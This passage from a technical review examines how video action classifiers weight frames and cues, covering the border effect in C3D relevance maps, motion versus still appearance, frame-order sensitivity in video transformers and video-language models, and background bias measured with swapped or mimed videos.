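Anders and colleagues describe the border effect as "an attempt by the network to look beyond the sequence received as input". The idea can be put in terms of information, without attributing intent to the network. Suppose that each frame of a video depends only on the one before it. Then, once the first and last frames of a clip are known, the frames between them add no information about the footage outside it. If the evidence for the label often lies outside the clip, training would reward a network for giving the end frames more weight.

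They predicted from this that the border effect would weaken when the clip covered more time. To test it, they varied the step size from 1/16 to 32, doubling it each time, without retraining the network. At 1/16 the clip is a single frame repeated 16 times, and at 1/2 it has eight different frames, each shown twice. Training used a step size of 1. At 32 the clip spans 481 frames of the original video, or 16 seconds at 30 frames a second.

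As predicted, B was large at small step sizes and fell as the step size grew. The demolition derby clip also fits, since it shows an almost motionless scene and has particularly high relevance at its ends.

However, padding would also produce this result. When a clip is one repeated frame, kernels that detect change have nothing to respond to inside it, so the edges stand out most. As the step size grows, successive frames differ more and the inside of the clip produces stronger responses. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

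Step sizes below 1 raise another problem because their clips consist of duplicated frames. In *Play Fair*, a study of how much each frame contributes to a prediction, Price and Damen (2020) warn that such clips can produce uncharacteristic responses because they differ from anything in the training data. A large B at these step sizes may therefore be weak evidence of how the network treats ordinary video. The decline from step size 1 upwards is better evidence, although widely spaced frames are also unlike the training clips.

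Retraining C3D on 64-frame clips would be a more direct test. If the network weights the end frames because its original training clips were too short, the border effect should be much weaker after retraining. If padding is the cause, the effect should remain.

### The gain in accuracy

The step size also affected how often the network was right. Anders and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if the true class was among the five with the highest scores. By this measure, accuracy was 60 percent at the step size used in training. It was low for the smallest step sizes, peaked at about 61 percent at a step size of 2, and then fell until a step size of 16. The improvement required only skipping every other frame.

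The gain of one percentage point is small, amounting to ten videos if the accuracy figures come from the same 1,000 videos as the maps. Picking the best of ten step sizes on the test videos also makes the result look somewhat better than it would on new ones. But accuracy rose and fell gradually around the peak, which would be less likely to happen by chance alone.

Even if the gain is real, it does not show that weakening the border effect improves accuracy. Beyond a step size of 2, B kept shrinking while accuracy dropped. If the border effect were what held accuracy back, the widest clips should have given the highest accuracy.

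A simpler explanation is that a wider clip contains more of the video. In *Temporal Relevance Analysis for Video Action Models*, Fan, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained a 3D network called I3D on Kinetics with either consecutive frames or frames spread evenly over the whole video. From a single 16-frame clip, it classified 60.0 percent of the videos correctly with consecutive frames and 72.5 percent with evenly spread frames. With eight frames, the figures were 56.3 and 69.6 percent.

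Fan and colleagues tested those networks on the same kind of clip used to train them, but C3D had learned from consecutive frames. A larger step size therefore gave it more of the video but also made movement appear faster than in its training clips. At a step size of 16, successive frames are half a second apart, and a runner's leg may have completed most of a stride between them. One would expect a peak at 2 if the extra information helps at first and the unfamiliar movement then outweighs it. This explanation does not involve the end frames. An engineer could have found the best step size by measuring accuracy alone, though the maps gave Anders and colleagues a reason to try different step sizes.

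### Do the end frames matter to the prediction?

High relevance on the end frames does not prove that the prediction depends on them. In their 2018 experiments, Anders and colleagues changed the frame spacing and the clip's starting point, but they did not remove or replace the first and last frames to see how far the score would fall.

A simple version of that test would replace frames 1 and 16 with copies of frames 2 and 15 and measure the drop in the class score. A second run would replace frames 8 and 9 with copies of frames 7 and 10. If the network relies more on the ends than on the middle, the first change should lower the score more. Consecutive frames differ very little, so the test would need many videos or longer runs of replaced frames.

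Price and Damen developed a more thorough method based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a reward fairly among players who earned it together. Here the frames are the players and the class score is the reward. The method adds a frame to every possible selection of the other frames and records how the score changes each time. The frame's value is an average of these changes in which every size of selection counts equally:

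φ(i) = average over s of the average over all selections X of s frames without i of [f(X with i) − f(X)].

Suppose a clip has only two frames and either one is enough for the label. The score is 0.1 with no frames and 0.9 with the first, the second or both. Deleting either frame from the full clip leaves the score at 0.9, just as covering one of the two swimmers barely changed the score. Adding the first frame to the empty clip raises the score by 0.8, but adding it when the second is already there adds nothing. The first frame's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, 0.4. By symmetry the second frame also gets 0.4, so the two values add up to the full 0.8 increase.

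The method requires a model that accepts different numbers of frames. Price and Damen mainly used one that processes each frame separately and then combines the results, so they did not have to fill gaps with copied frames. C3D always needs 16 frames, so the method would not apply to it without changes.

Two of their examples are relevant to the border effect because the maps differ at the ends of the clip. In a video of someone closing a cupboard, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients highlight only the first frame, while the Shapley values also highlight the frame where the door has just shut. In a video of a spinning key, the two gradient-based methods favour the last frame, while the Shapley values favour one where the key is visibly spinning. These examples show that a peak at the end of a clip can depend on the method that made the map, but two examples do not establish a general bias,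 and the network was not C3D.

### The lookahead effect and opening titles

Under DTD, the later frames of a clip received slightly more relevance than the earlier ones. The slope of 0.0007 per frame adds up to about 0.01 between frame 1 and frame 16. The fitted shares of the end frames exceed that of frame 8 by more than 0.05, so this lookahead effect is much weaker than the effect at the ends of the clip.

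The lookahead effect also changes direction with the method. Sensitivity analysis gives a slope of −0.0012, so earlier frames score higher, and it would be wrong to describe the network as generally favouring later frames. The border effect appears with both methods.

Anders and colleagues suspected that the lookahead effect comes from the beginnings of videos. Many videos open with a title screen, and frames that show only text would be of little use for classification. To test this, they moved the clip through each video in steps of eight frames, from the first frame (offset 0) to offset 256. L was high at offsets 0, 8 and 16, and low and constant after that. They took this as support for the idea that uninformative opening frames cause the effect.

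The timing fits that general idea better than it fits title screens. All three clips with a high L lie within the first 32 frames, or about 1.1 seconds at 30 frames a second. A title shown for three seconds would fill all three clips, so their later frames would be no more informative than their earlier ones. L can rise in these clips only if the picture changes within the first second or so, as it does when a video fades in from black. Longer titles should raise L at the later offsets where the action replaces them, although the rise at any one offset would be small if titles varied widely in length. Anders and colleagues could have checked the explanation by separating the videos that open with a title from those that do not.

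An uninformative opening might also explain why the two methods disagree. A blank or dark frame contributes little to the score, so DTD gives it little relevance. Sensitivity analysis could score it highly, as it did the yellow flowers in front of the rooster, because almost anything added to the frame might change the prediction. This also needs testing, by comparing the two methods' slopes at each offset.

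### Why a preference for clip ends is not a spurious cue

A frame's position in its clip cannot help the network tell one sport from another, because every clip of every sport has a first and a last frame. Position is therefore not a spurious cue, which would have to correlate with the label. Anders, Montavon and colleagues (2019) note in *Understanding Patch-Based Learning of Video Data by Explaining Predictions*, the book version of the study, that training clips start at random offsets. The same frame of a tennis match can therefore be the first frame of one clip, the eighth of another and the last of a third.

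The border effect is better understood as a product of clip training that affects how the network weights its input. The network may still give too little weight to a decisive moment, such as a racket meeting a ball, if it falls on frame 8. But it would make this mistake in any sport or setting, whereas a shortcut fails when the setting changes.

A title screen can be a spurious cue. Suppose one channel uploaded most of the mushing videos in the training set and opened each with the same blue logo. A network could learn to predict "mushing" whenever the logo appears, just as the Fisher vector model predicted "horse" when an image contained the copyright tag.

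Anders and colleagues did not find such a shortcut. They use the mushing clip to illustrate an opening title, but the DTD map puts the most relevance on the clip's final frames. The network misclassified the clip as gridiron football. The map does not suggest that the title caused this error, but it cannot rule that out, because evidence against mushing would not appear in a map of the score for gridiron football.

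A low L does not prove that a network ignores titles, because the relevance shares in a clip always add up to 1. If a logo appears in all 16 frames, all the relevance falls on frames with the logo, and L may be close to zero even if the logo alone decides the prediction. A researcher can test for this shortcut by checking where the relevance falls within the picture, then pasting the logo onto a video of another sport to see whether the prediction changes.

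### Evidence from other networks

Fan and colleagues made the closest later check by applying a variant of LRP to I3D and to TAM, a network that needs less computation and handles space and time separately. Both networks produce a prediction at every frame and average these predictions. For each prediction, they computed the relevance of every input frame, which gives a 16 by 16 table for a 16-frame clip. To remove relevance common to all classes, they made a second map with the sign of the class's final weights reversed, subtracted it from the first and kept only the positive differences.

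The frames at the beginning and end contributed more on Kinetics, but the middle frames contributed more on Something-Something V2, a collection of short videos in which people handle objects. Training a convolutional network on video therefore does not always produce a border effect. The effect also seems to depend on where in the video the useful evidence tends to be.

Fan and colleagues suggest another reason for high relevance at the ends, which is that the first and last frames in a consecutive run are likely to differ most. Statistically, the end frames also matter most when estimating the speed of a steadily moving object from its positions in 16 frames. The least-squares formula multiplies each position by its distance in time from the middle of the clip, so frames 1 and 16, which are 7.5 steps away, count 15 times as much as frames 8 and 9, which are half a step away. A network that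 measures movement could favour the ends for this reason alone. But this cannot be the whole explanation for C3D, whose border effect was strong even when all 16 frames were identical.

As published, the results on Kinetics cannot count for or against the idea that short clips cause the border effect, because it is unclear which clips produced them. In the main text, Fan and colleagues report higher relevance at the ends for networks whose frames were spread over the whole video. Almost none of the video lies outside such a clip, so a lack of context could hardly be the cause. In the appendix, they compare spread-out with consecutive frames, but they attribute both the pattern with high relevance at the ends and the one with high relevance in the middle to spread-out frames. Their reasoning there suggests that consecutive frames produced the high relevance at the ends, which would agree with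 the findings of Anders and colleagues.

Fan and colleagues also ran a test that comes close to removing the end frames. For the prediction made at one frame, they kept only a window of frames around it and overwrote everything outside with copies of the window's own first and last frames. They repeated this for every frame and averaged the predictions. Accuracy stopped improving once the window reached about eight frames on Kinetics and about ten on Something-Something V2. The predictions made in the middle of a long clip therefore require little information from its ends. The averaged prediction can still depend on the end frames, because the windows near the ends include them.

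Fan and colleagues left transformers out of their study, and no one appears to have published a replication of the border effect on a video transformer. *vid-TLDR* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found a different bias in the first layer of UMT, a transformer that matches videos with text. Later frames received less attention regardless of their importance, so the bias was towards the beginning rather than both ends. Attention in one layer also measures something different from a share of the class score.

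*VideoLightFormer* (2021) reports Integrated Gradients scores for 16 input frames, which is closer to the original measurement. In the example shown, the transformer's scores peak at three separate moments, while those of TSM, a convolutional network, peak only once. Trędowicz and colleagues found that, for a state-space model, Layer-CAM often gives the first frame the highest relevance, while their own method also marks later moments. The order in which such a network scans the frames can itself produce this kind of bias.

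Researchers could run a proper replication by averaging the importance scores of individual frames over many clips, fitting the same parabola and comparing B before and after training. *STAA* (2024) provides such scores for every frame of a transformer's input, and perturbation methods would also work. To test Anders and colleagues' explanation, researchers could also train one copy of the model on short clips and another on frames spread over whole videos.

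## Whether classifiers use motion or still appearance

A relevance map of a tennis clip may mark the racket in every frame. The network could be responding to the racket's shape, which is visible in a single frame, or to its swing, which is visible only across several. The map doesn't show which, because it gives each pixel one number that combines both. Shape and motion are also hard to separate inside the network, since most 3D kernels respond both to a pattern within a frame and to how that pattern changes.

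Researchers have tried to separate motion from still appearance by analysing relevance maps, examining the inside of the network and changing the order of the frames. Most of the networks they tested rely more on still appearance than on motion, though the balance depends on the training videos and method. Relevance maps give the weakest evidence of the three approaches.

### Subtracting a frozen frame

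Hiley, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Discriminating Spatial and Temporal Relevance in Deep Taylor Decompositions*, tried to isolate motion by removing it from the clip. They took one frame, repeated it until it filled the clip, and computed a DTD map of this frozen clip for the same class. Nothing moves in a frozen clip, so they treated its relevance as the spatial part and subtracted it from the original map:

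R_motion(p, t) = R(p, t) − R_frozen(p, t).

They filled the clip with copies because black frames would have created a sudden change that looks like motion.

The network was C3D, fine-tuned on UCF101. For a clip of a man doing pull-ups, the original map marked most of the scene, especially edges. After the subtraction, positive relevance remained on his head and the core of his body, while the background, the metal frame and the video's watermark turned negative. In a tennis serve, the subtraction made the ball and the player's upper body stand out, whereas the original map had barely distinguished them from the lawn and a building.

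In the pull-ups clip, motion relevance appeared only at the highest and lowest points of the exercise. Hiley and colleagues suggest that the change of direction influences the network's prediction. But in the frames they show, those points fall at the start and end of the clip, where C3D tends to have high relevance, so the border effect may contribute to this pattern.

The subtraction works only if the frozen clip isolates one part of the original decision, and the predictions suggest that it does not. The network labelled four frozen frames of the pull-ups clip as wall push-ups, golf swing and, twice, clean and jerk (a weightlifting movement). Yet the frozen frames received more relevance for pull-ups than the same frames did in the moving clip, which could not happen if the frozen relevance were only part of the original. Hiley and colleagues call their method an approximation.

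Hiley, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Motion Relevance for Activity Recognition in Video Deep Learning Models*, added two objections to the earlier method. Frozen clips are unlike the network's training data, so their maps may not be faithful, and the computing time grows with the number of frames.

The changed predictions are arguably more informative than the subtracted maps. They suggest that the network relied on something a single frame does not contain, which could be the movement or the other poses in the clip. However, the network may just handle frozen clips badly.

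### Filtering the map along time

Hiley and colleagues then proposed selective relevance, which needs no extra clips. It works in four steps:

1. Compute a relevance map R with any method, such as DTD or Grad-CAM.
2. Run a Sobel filter over the map along the time axis. The Sobel filter is a standard tool for finding edges in pictures, and along time it finds sudden changes.
3. Mark every point where the filter's output exceeds a threshold, which Hiley and colleagues set at four standard deviations.
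4. Keep the original relevance at the marked points and set the rest to zero.

Apart from some smoothing over neighbouring pixels, a standard Sobel filter computes

G(p, t) = R(p, t+1) − R(p, t−1).

Suppose the threshold is 3. A pixel on the tennis net has a relevance of 5 in three successive frames, so its change is 0 and the method drops it, however relevant it is. A pixel in the racket's path has relevances of 0, 2 and 6. Its change is 6, so the method keeps it in the map with the middle frame's relevance of 2. Taken literally, the published rule keeps only pixels whose relevance rises, because a fall gives a negative output.

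The filter runs on the relevance map because a filter on the video would find every sharp movement, including those the network doesn't use. If a spectator waves a flag that has no relevance to the network's decision, the map stays near zero there and the filter finds nothing. In a jet-ski clip, the surf and buoys also moved, but the filtered DTD map kept only the jet ski.

### How much relevance survived

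Hiley and colleagues tested the method on a C3D network with 74 percent accuracy on UCF101, using 12,219 clips from 1,010 videos. They used optical flow as a reference for motion and measured the percentage of points with positive relevance that also had positive flow.

They also tested Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the coarse Grad-CAM map by a fine-grained gradient map called Guided Backpropagation. The last two columns show how much of each original map the filter kept:

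| Method | Overlap with flow, original map | Overlap with flow, filtered map | Relevant points kept | Relevance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD | 27.79% | 41.09% | 7.7% | 10.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 28.17% | 36.12% | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 42.89% | 45.76% | 41.9% | 36.9% |

Hiley and colleagues conclude from the DTD and Grad-CAM figures that around 90 percent of what is relevant to the network's output is stable over time and therefore probably context. They take the agreement between the two methods as a sign that the network itself is biased towards context.

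The threshold alone could produce much of that result. In any set of numbers, at most one in 16 can lie four or more standard deviations from the mean. If the standard deviation is that of the filter's output, the method must discard at least 15 in every 16 points, whatever the network does. A DTD map spreads relevance over much of the picture, so the method can keep few of its relevant points. It can keep a much larger share from a sparse map, such as one made by Guided Grad-CAM. Hiley and colleagues recommend tuning the threshold for each dataset, and a lower one would have given a smaller figure for context.

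Another problem with the Grad-CAM result is that the map had only two time steps, stretched over 16 frames, so its relevance could hardly change sharply over time even if the network relied entirely on motion.

### Changing relevance is not the same as using motion

Suppose a network examines each frame separately and recognises tennis by the shape of the racket. As the racket moves across the picture, each pixel in its path changes from irrelevant to relevant and back. Selective relevance therefore keeps the racket, even though this network cannot use motion. The border effect could also change the relevance of a motionless object near the ends of a clip.

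Selective relevance can also miss motion. A spinning wheel stays in the same place, so a network that recognises the spin may give it the same relevance in every frame, and the filter would then remove it. The method makes a cluttered map easier to read by finding places where relevance changes, but it does not show which cue the network uses there.

Optical flow is a questionable reference when the camera moves. If the camera follows a runner, the track and the stands move through the picture while the runner stays near the centre. Relevance on the stands then counts as correctly placed on motion, and relevance on the runner's torso may not. Hiley and colleagues did not measure how much of the motion the maps had found, because a moving camera produces flow unrelated to the activity. The same flow also affects the overlap they did report. Estimating the camera's movement and subtracting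 it from the flow would give a fairer reference.

Even on steady footage, the overlap is hard to interpret without a baseline. If a map marked points at random, its overlap would equal the share of the picture that moves, perhaps 10 percent in one video and 50 percent in another. The filter did shift the DTD maps towards moving areas, raising the overlap from 27.79 to 41.09 percent, but almost 59 percent of the points left after filtering still lay outside those areas.

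Camera movement can also be a spurious cue. If camera operators follow every runner but keep the camera still for weightlifters, a network could separate the two classes by the motion of the background rather than the motion of the athlete.

### Pairs of videos that share one factor

Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, measured motion and appearance inside the network rather than in a relevance map. They call information static if it comes from single frames and dynamic if it requires several. Dynamic information is broader than motion, since a light flashing in place is also dynamic.

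They made two kinds of video pairs. In a dynamic pair, the same video appears in two artificial painting styles, which changes colours and textures but keeps the movement. In a static pair, the videos have the same style and frames, but the frames are shuffled.

Each channel in a layer of the network responds to one learned pattern. Kowal and colleagues averaged each channel's response over the whole clip to get one number per channel and video. They then calculated how strongly these numbers correlate between the two videos in a pair, across the dataset. A channel that responds to green grass should give similar values when the frames are shuffled and different ones when the grass turns blue. A channel that responds to upward movement should do the opposite.

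They converted the correlations into shares of the layer:

share(F) = exp(S_F) / [exp(S_static) + exp(S_dynamic) + exp(1)].

S_F is the layer's overall correlation for pairs that share factor F. The last term stands for a pair of identical videos, whose correlation is 1. Because of this term, the static and dynamic shares do not add up to 100 percent.

The table gives the shares in the last layer of two networks, each trained on three datasets. SlowOnly takes 8 frames with a step size of 8, and FastOnly takes 32 frames with a step size of 2, so both cover about the same length of video. The figures come from *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* (Kowal, Siam and colleagues, 2022), the extended version of the study, which revised the figures for Something-Something V2.

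| Training data | SlowOnly, static | SlowOnly, dynamic | FastOnly, static | FastOnly, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 | 38.4% | 21.4% | 30.9% | 27.3% |
| Diving48 | 34.0% | 23.1% | 27.3% | 23.8% |
| Something-Something V2 | 32.6% | 23.6% | 23.0% | 28.5% |

The static share is larger in five of the six cases. The formula compresses differences, so the gap between 21.4 and 38.4 percent is wider than it looks. Even if shuffling changed nothing and restyling removed all correlation, the shares would be only 15.5 and 42.2 percent. SlowOnly's shares on Kinetics imply a correlation of about 0.95 after shuffling and only 0.37 after restyling.

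On Kinetics, Kowal and colleagues also tested the 3D networks I3D and X3D, the 2D convolutional network C2D, and the transformers MViT and TimeSformer. Every single-stream network except FastOnly was strongly biased towards static information. I3D and SlowOnly had about as large a dynamic share as C2D, so 3D kernels do not guarantee that a network learns much about motion.

SlowFast, which combines a slow and a fast branch, did better. Its fast branch held considerable dynamic information and passed some of it to the slow branch, raising the slow branch's dynamic share by 3.3 percentage points at an early stage. In most networks, the balance between static and dynamic information settled during the first half of training.

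### What the static share leaves open

Diving48 is a dataset of dives whose classes can differ by only one rotation or flip. Its creators intended that networks would be unable to classify the dives from still appearance. Yet networks trained on it had dynamic shares close to those of networks trained on Kinetics. To check this, Kowal and colleagues trained and tested the networks on shuffled frames. Compared with using ordered frames, accuracy fell little on Diving48 and Kinetics but much more on Something-Something V2, where "moving something from left to right" and the reverse are separate classes.

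A network that relies on static information may still need more than one frame to identify a dive. A shuffled clip contains every pose the diver passed through, so a network could identify the dive from the collection of poses without using their order. This counts as static information when measured with the static pairs, because shuffling leaves the collection unchanged. "Static" in the results therefore includes more than Kowal and colleagues' definition suggests.

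The measure can also overstate dynamic information, because restyling a video changes its colours and textures but largely preserves outlines. A channel that responds to a racket's outline gives similar values in both styles and so counts towards the dynamic share. Kowal and colleagues name shape as a confounder and consider it infeasible to separate shape completely from dynamic information, because seeing an object move also reveals its boundary.

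The measure also does not show that the classifier uses the information detected in it. Kowal and colleagues took a step towards testing this with StaticDropout, which switches off static channels at intervals during training. The network encoded more dynamic information as they switched off more channels, and the method can improve accuracy on datasets that require motion.

Removing static channels may also remove some motion information, because many channels carry both. Yang, Liu and Nie (2026), in *Beyond Head Importance*, found a similar overlap in video transformers, whose layers each run several attention computations, called heads, in parallel. They ranked all 384 heads in a model called V-JEPA by importance for recognising actions and disabled the top quarter. Accuracy fell by 34.3 percentage points for actions, 31.1 for the direction of movement and 30.6 for a task based on objects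 and scenes. The same heads support all three tasks, so there may be no separate motion component to inspect or remove.

### Frame order in video transformers

Shuffling or reversing the frames of a test video is a more direct check of whether a classifier uses motion. If the prediction never changes, the classifier does not depend on frame order.

In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) compared four transformers of similar size on Something-Something V2. They trained only a small classifier on top of each, leaving the transformers unchanged. V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2.1 had learned by predicting the internal representation of hidden parts of a video. VideoMAEv2 had learned by reconstructing hidden pixels, and VideoPrism had learned partly by matching videos with text.

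When Alrasheed and colleagues reversed the videos, the two V-JEPA models were the most likely to switch to the opposite class, for example from pushing to pulling. They scored each model by multiplying the fraction of its changed predictions that landed on an opposite class by the amount its representation had shifted. The V-JEPA models scored 2.4 times as high as VideoMAEv2 and nine times as high as VideoPrism. A switch to the opposite class is better evidence that a model uses motion than a fall in accuracy is, because a model that simply failed on reversed videos would not be expected to favor that class.

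Alrasheed and colleagues also replaced whole clips with a single repeated frame and compared the representations. The similarity was 0.863 for VideoPrism, 0.603 for V-JEPA 2.1 and 0.343 for V-JEPA 2, where 1 means the two representations point in the same direction. They conclude that one frame accounts for nearly all of VideoPrism's representation. But VideoPrism's similarity stayed above 0.77 even when they replaced the video with pure noise, so 0.863 is less striking than it appears. The reversal test is stronger evidence that the models differ.

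How much a model relies on frame order also depends on which other cues are available. *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures* (2026) reports on models trained to identify people from their basketball free throws. Training and testing on shuffled frames lowered accuracy only moderately with ordinary video, but much more with silhouettes, which hide the face and the jersey, especially for VideoMAEv2. The same type of model can therefore learn from movement when appearance is no longer enough to identify the person.

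### Frame order in video language models

A video language model receives frames together with a written question and answers in text. *What Happens When* (2025) reports that two sizes of one such model, LLaVA-OneVision, kept over 82 percent of their accuracy on nine benchmarks when the frames were shuffled. That figure can understate how much order matters. If a model falls from 60 to 50 percent on questions with four options, it keeps 83 percent of its accuracy but loses 29 percent of its advantage over guessing. Many questions may also not require knowing the order.

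Facial expression recognition allows a better comparison, because other models do use frame order for this task. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026), shuffling the frames changed the score of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL from 0.5511 to 0.5538 on the DFEW dataset. The scores of models that process only video fell sharply, which suggests that frame order carries useful information that Qwen3-VL did not use.

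Language models can be sensitive to frame order when answering questions about time. In *Causality Matters*, Shi, Long and colleagues (2025) reversed the frames given to Qwen2.5-VL, and the probability of the correct answer fell by up to 15.45 percentage points. When they kept the frames in order and reversed only the position numbers that mark each frame's place in the sequence, the probability fell by at most 1.76 points.

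The model can still detect the order because each frame can use information only from the frames before it, so information accumulates towards the last one. When Shi and colleagues limited the information available to the question to one of the four internal frames, the score fell by more than 8 points on multiple-choice questions if that frame was the first, but typically by less than 2 if it was the last. Other models may work differently. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) describes one that gets the order from the position numbers instead of the visual sequence.

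Shi and colleagues used TempCompass, a benchmark designed to test the understanding of time. A high score on it does not reliably show that a model is sensitive to frame order. *IsoVRBench* (2026) tested nine models that rate the quality of videos and found no significant correlation between their sensitivity to shuffling and their rank on any of five published benchmarks, including TempCompass. Nine models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but researchers still have to shuffle the frames to find out whether a model uses their order.

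Training can raise a model's accuracy without making it rely more on the order of frames. In *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026), training with automatically checked answers raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 37.1 to 41.9 percent on questions about simulated collisions. The trained model scored 42.9 percent when the frames were shuffled. Training also raised accuracy from 17.1 to 27.6 percent when the model was given no frames, so some of the improvement may have nothing to do with the video. The test had only 105 questions, so a small benefit from the correct order could have gone unnoticed.

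Training aimed specifically at frame order has had a clearer effect. *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026) reports gains of 10.7 and 12.6 points on two tests of retrieving videos from time-sensitive descriptions, and shuffling the frames reduced these gains to −0.5 and +0.6. *ORDO* (2026) reports a similar pattern on TOMATO, a benchmark for reasoning about time. Shuffling or reversing the frames lowered the original models' scores by about 9 points and the specially trained models' scores by 24 to 30.

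Before this training, one of the original models, Qwen3.5-9B, already contained information about the correct label that it did not use in its answers. A simple classifier could predict the label from the model's internal values with 83 to 84 percent accuracy in the early and middle layers. By the final layer, this accuracy had dropped to 60 percent, and the model's own answers were right 52 percent of the time, no better than chance.

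## People placed on the wrong background

Whether a classifier passes or fails a frame-shuffling test, it may be labeling each video by its setting. Background bias is the tendency to predict the action that fits the setting rather than the action the person performs. To measure it, researchers cut the person out of a video of action A and place them on the background of a video of a different action, B. Human accuracy is the share of these videos that the classifier labels A, and background error is the share it labels B.

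Suppose a researcher puts violinists on baseball fields in 100 videos. If the classifier labels 20 of them "playing violin", 50 "playing baseball" and 30 something else, human accuracy is 20 percent and background error is 50 percent. Most classifiers tested this way predict the action that matches the background more often than the one the person is performing.

### Making the swapped videos

Chung, Wu and Russakovsky (2022), in *Enabling Detailed Action Recognition Evaluation Through Video Dataset Augmentation*, automated the procedure in a toolkit called HAT. Each of its Action Swap videos combines two videos from the Kinetics-400 validation set. One network marks the pixels that belong to people in every frame of the first video. Another erases the people from the second and fills the gaps with plausible background. The software then pastes the people from the first video onto this background.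 Chung and colleagues kept only the videos in which people fill 5 to 50 percent of every frame, 5,631 of 19,877, and placed the people from each one on three different backgrounds.

They made four sets, which differ in where the background comes from. To find out how similar the settings of two actions are, they ran a scene classifier on the videos of each action and compared the average results. The table shows the scores of one network, a version of SlowFast that labels 78.1 percent of the original validation videos correctly:

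| Source of the background | Human accuracy | Background error |
|---|---|---|
| Another video of the same action | 69.6% | n/a |
| An action with a similar setting | 29.2% | 29.4% |
| Any other action | 18.2% | 33.6% |
| An action with a very different setting | 15.4% | 40.0% |

Across all 74 networks they tested, human accuracy averaged 16.8 percent and background error 29.5 percent when the background came from a random other action. Human accuracy also depends on the background, so it doesn't measure only what a network gets from the person. In the table, it is almost twice as high with similar settings as with very different ones, probably because a similar setting is also evidence for action A.

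HAT also treats objects in a person's hands as background. When it moves someone drinking coffee into a new video, the mug stays in the original. This lowers human accuracy, and it means background error includes reliance on objects as well as on places.

Chung and colleagues also tested the networks on videos with the people erased and nobody pasted in. The networks kept about 70 percent of their original accuracy. TSM networks kept 70.3 percent when trained on closely spaced frames and 67.5 percent when trained on frames spread over the whole video. This fits the idea that networks trained on short clips rely more on cues from the setting. But the difference is small, and Chung and colleagues used published networks without retraining them, so other differences in training may have contributed.

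### Actions mimed without their setting

Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2019) avoided editing by collecting videos of people miming. Their dataset, Mimetics, has 713 YouTube clips covering 50 of the Kinetics actions. They searched for words such as "miming" and "invisible" in several languages, watched hours of further video, and made sure that a human observer could recognise each action. In one clip, someone pretends to play the piano on a table covered with a cloth, and a 3D network classifies the action as "massage back". In another, soccer players celebrate a goal by pretending to bowl, and the network predicts "shooting goal (soccer)".

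That network scored 74.5 percent on Kinetics and 8.6 percent on Mimetics. On the 584 clips in which neither an object nor the scene gives a clue, it scored 4.5 percent. Random guessing among the 400 Kinetics labels would give 0.25 percent.

The low scores have other causes besides the missing setting. Mimes exaggerate, and the network did worse on clips with mime artists (4.9 percent) than on the others (9.8 percent). Kinetics also has separate classes for eating different foods, which are hard to tell apart without the food. But a comparison with a network that uses body-pose features suggests that context matters too. The pose network scored only 32.8 percent on Kinetics, less than half the 3D network's score, yet it beat the 3D network on Mimetics, with 14.2 percent. If the mimed actions were simply harder, one would expect the 3D network to stay ahead.

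In a separate experiment, Weinzaepfel and Rogez covered the people in the Kinetics training videos with grey boxes. A network trained on these videos still classified 65.7 percent of the original test videos correctly. The network may have seen parts of people during training, although Weinzaepfel and Rogez say it never saw a human. Their person detector found nobody in 15.3 percent of Kinetics videos, including many that show only a head or a hand, and these videos may have stayed in the training set. The result still shows that objects and scenes are enough to classify much of Kinetics.

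*Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?* (2025) describes a newer set of 86 mimed actions, made by recording two actors with motion capture and rendering their movements. Recording actors avoids the long search for suitable videos. Both kinds of mimed video test whether a model can recognize an action without its usual setting. But in many of them the background doesn't suggest a different action, so those videos can't show whether a model would wrongly choose the background's action.

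### Which models follow the background

*Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025), a workshop paper presented in December, used HAT Action Swap to compare three kinds of model. Slow-Only is a video classifier with a fixed list of labels. CLIP and SigLIP2 compare a picture with written labels and choose the best match. InternVL3 is a video language model.

The scores depend heavily on how many answers a model can choose from. With all 400 Kinetics labels, Slow-Only had a human accuracy of 11.71 percent and a background error of 26.24 percent. With five choices (the person's action, the background's action and three random others), the figures rose to 35.81 and 55.41 percent. A shorter list leaves fewer ways to be wrong, so only scores from the same format are comparable. These are the results with five choices, where the last column is the remainder:

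| Model | Human accuracy | Background error | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only | 35.81% | 55.41% | 8.78% |
| CLIP | 29.25% | 53.66% | 17.09% |
| SigLIP2 | 25.46% | 58.91% | 15.63% |
| InternVL3-8B | 40.29% | 48.84% | 10.87% |
| InternVL3-78B | 45.73% | 48.39% | 5.88% |

Every model chose the background's action more often than the person's, although InternVL3-78B came close to an even split. The two InternVL3 models reflect a wider finding that increasing model size raises human accuracy without lowering background error. The 78B model has almost ten times as many weights as the 8B model, and its human accuracy is 5.44 points higher, but its background error is only 0.45 points lower. Nearly all of the gain came from choosing the three random answers less often.

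Chung and colleagues had found something similar with more training data. With pretraining on 65 million social-media videos, a network's human accuracy rose from 19.5 to 25.3 percent, but its background error also rose slightly, from 30.8 to 32.1 percent.

Giving InternVL3 more frames raised human accuracy and lowered background error. Zhou and colleagues conclude that information about time directs the model towards human motion. However, the model may just have benefited from seeing more poses. Shuffling the frames would test this.

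The number of frames also complicates the comparison between models. CLIP and SigLIP2 received only the middle frame of each video, so they could not use motion. The lack of motion, rather than their training, may partly explain their low human accuracy.

Some backgrounds mislead CLIP far more than others. When CLIP chose among all 400 labels, the background of "presenting weather forecast" produced a background error of 89.09 percent and a human accuracy of 3.64 percent. Zhou and colleagues explain that the bias is strongest when a background is distinctive and nearly always appears with one action. Backgrounds from "dancing ballet" and "playing clarinet" produced no background errors. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to settings that suit many actions, but it may also be that CLIP rarely chooses these labels when the dancer or player is missing.

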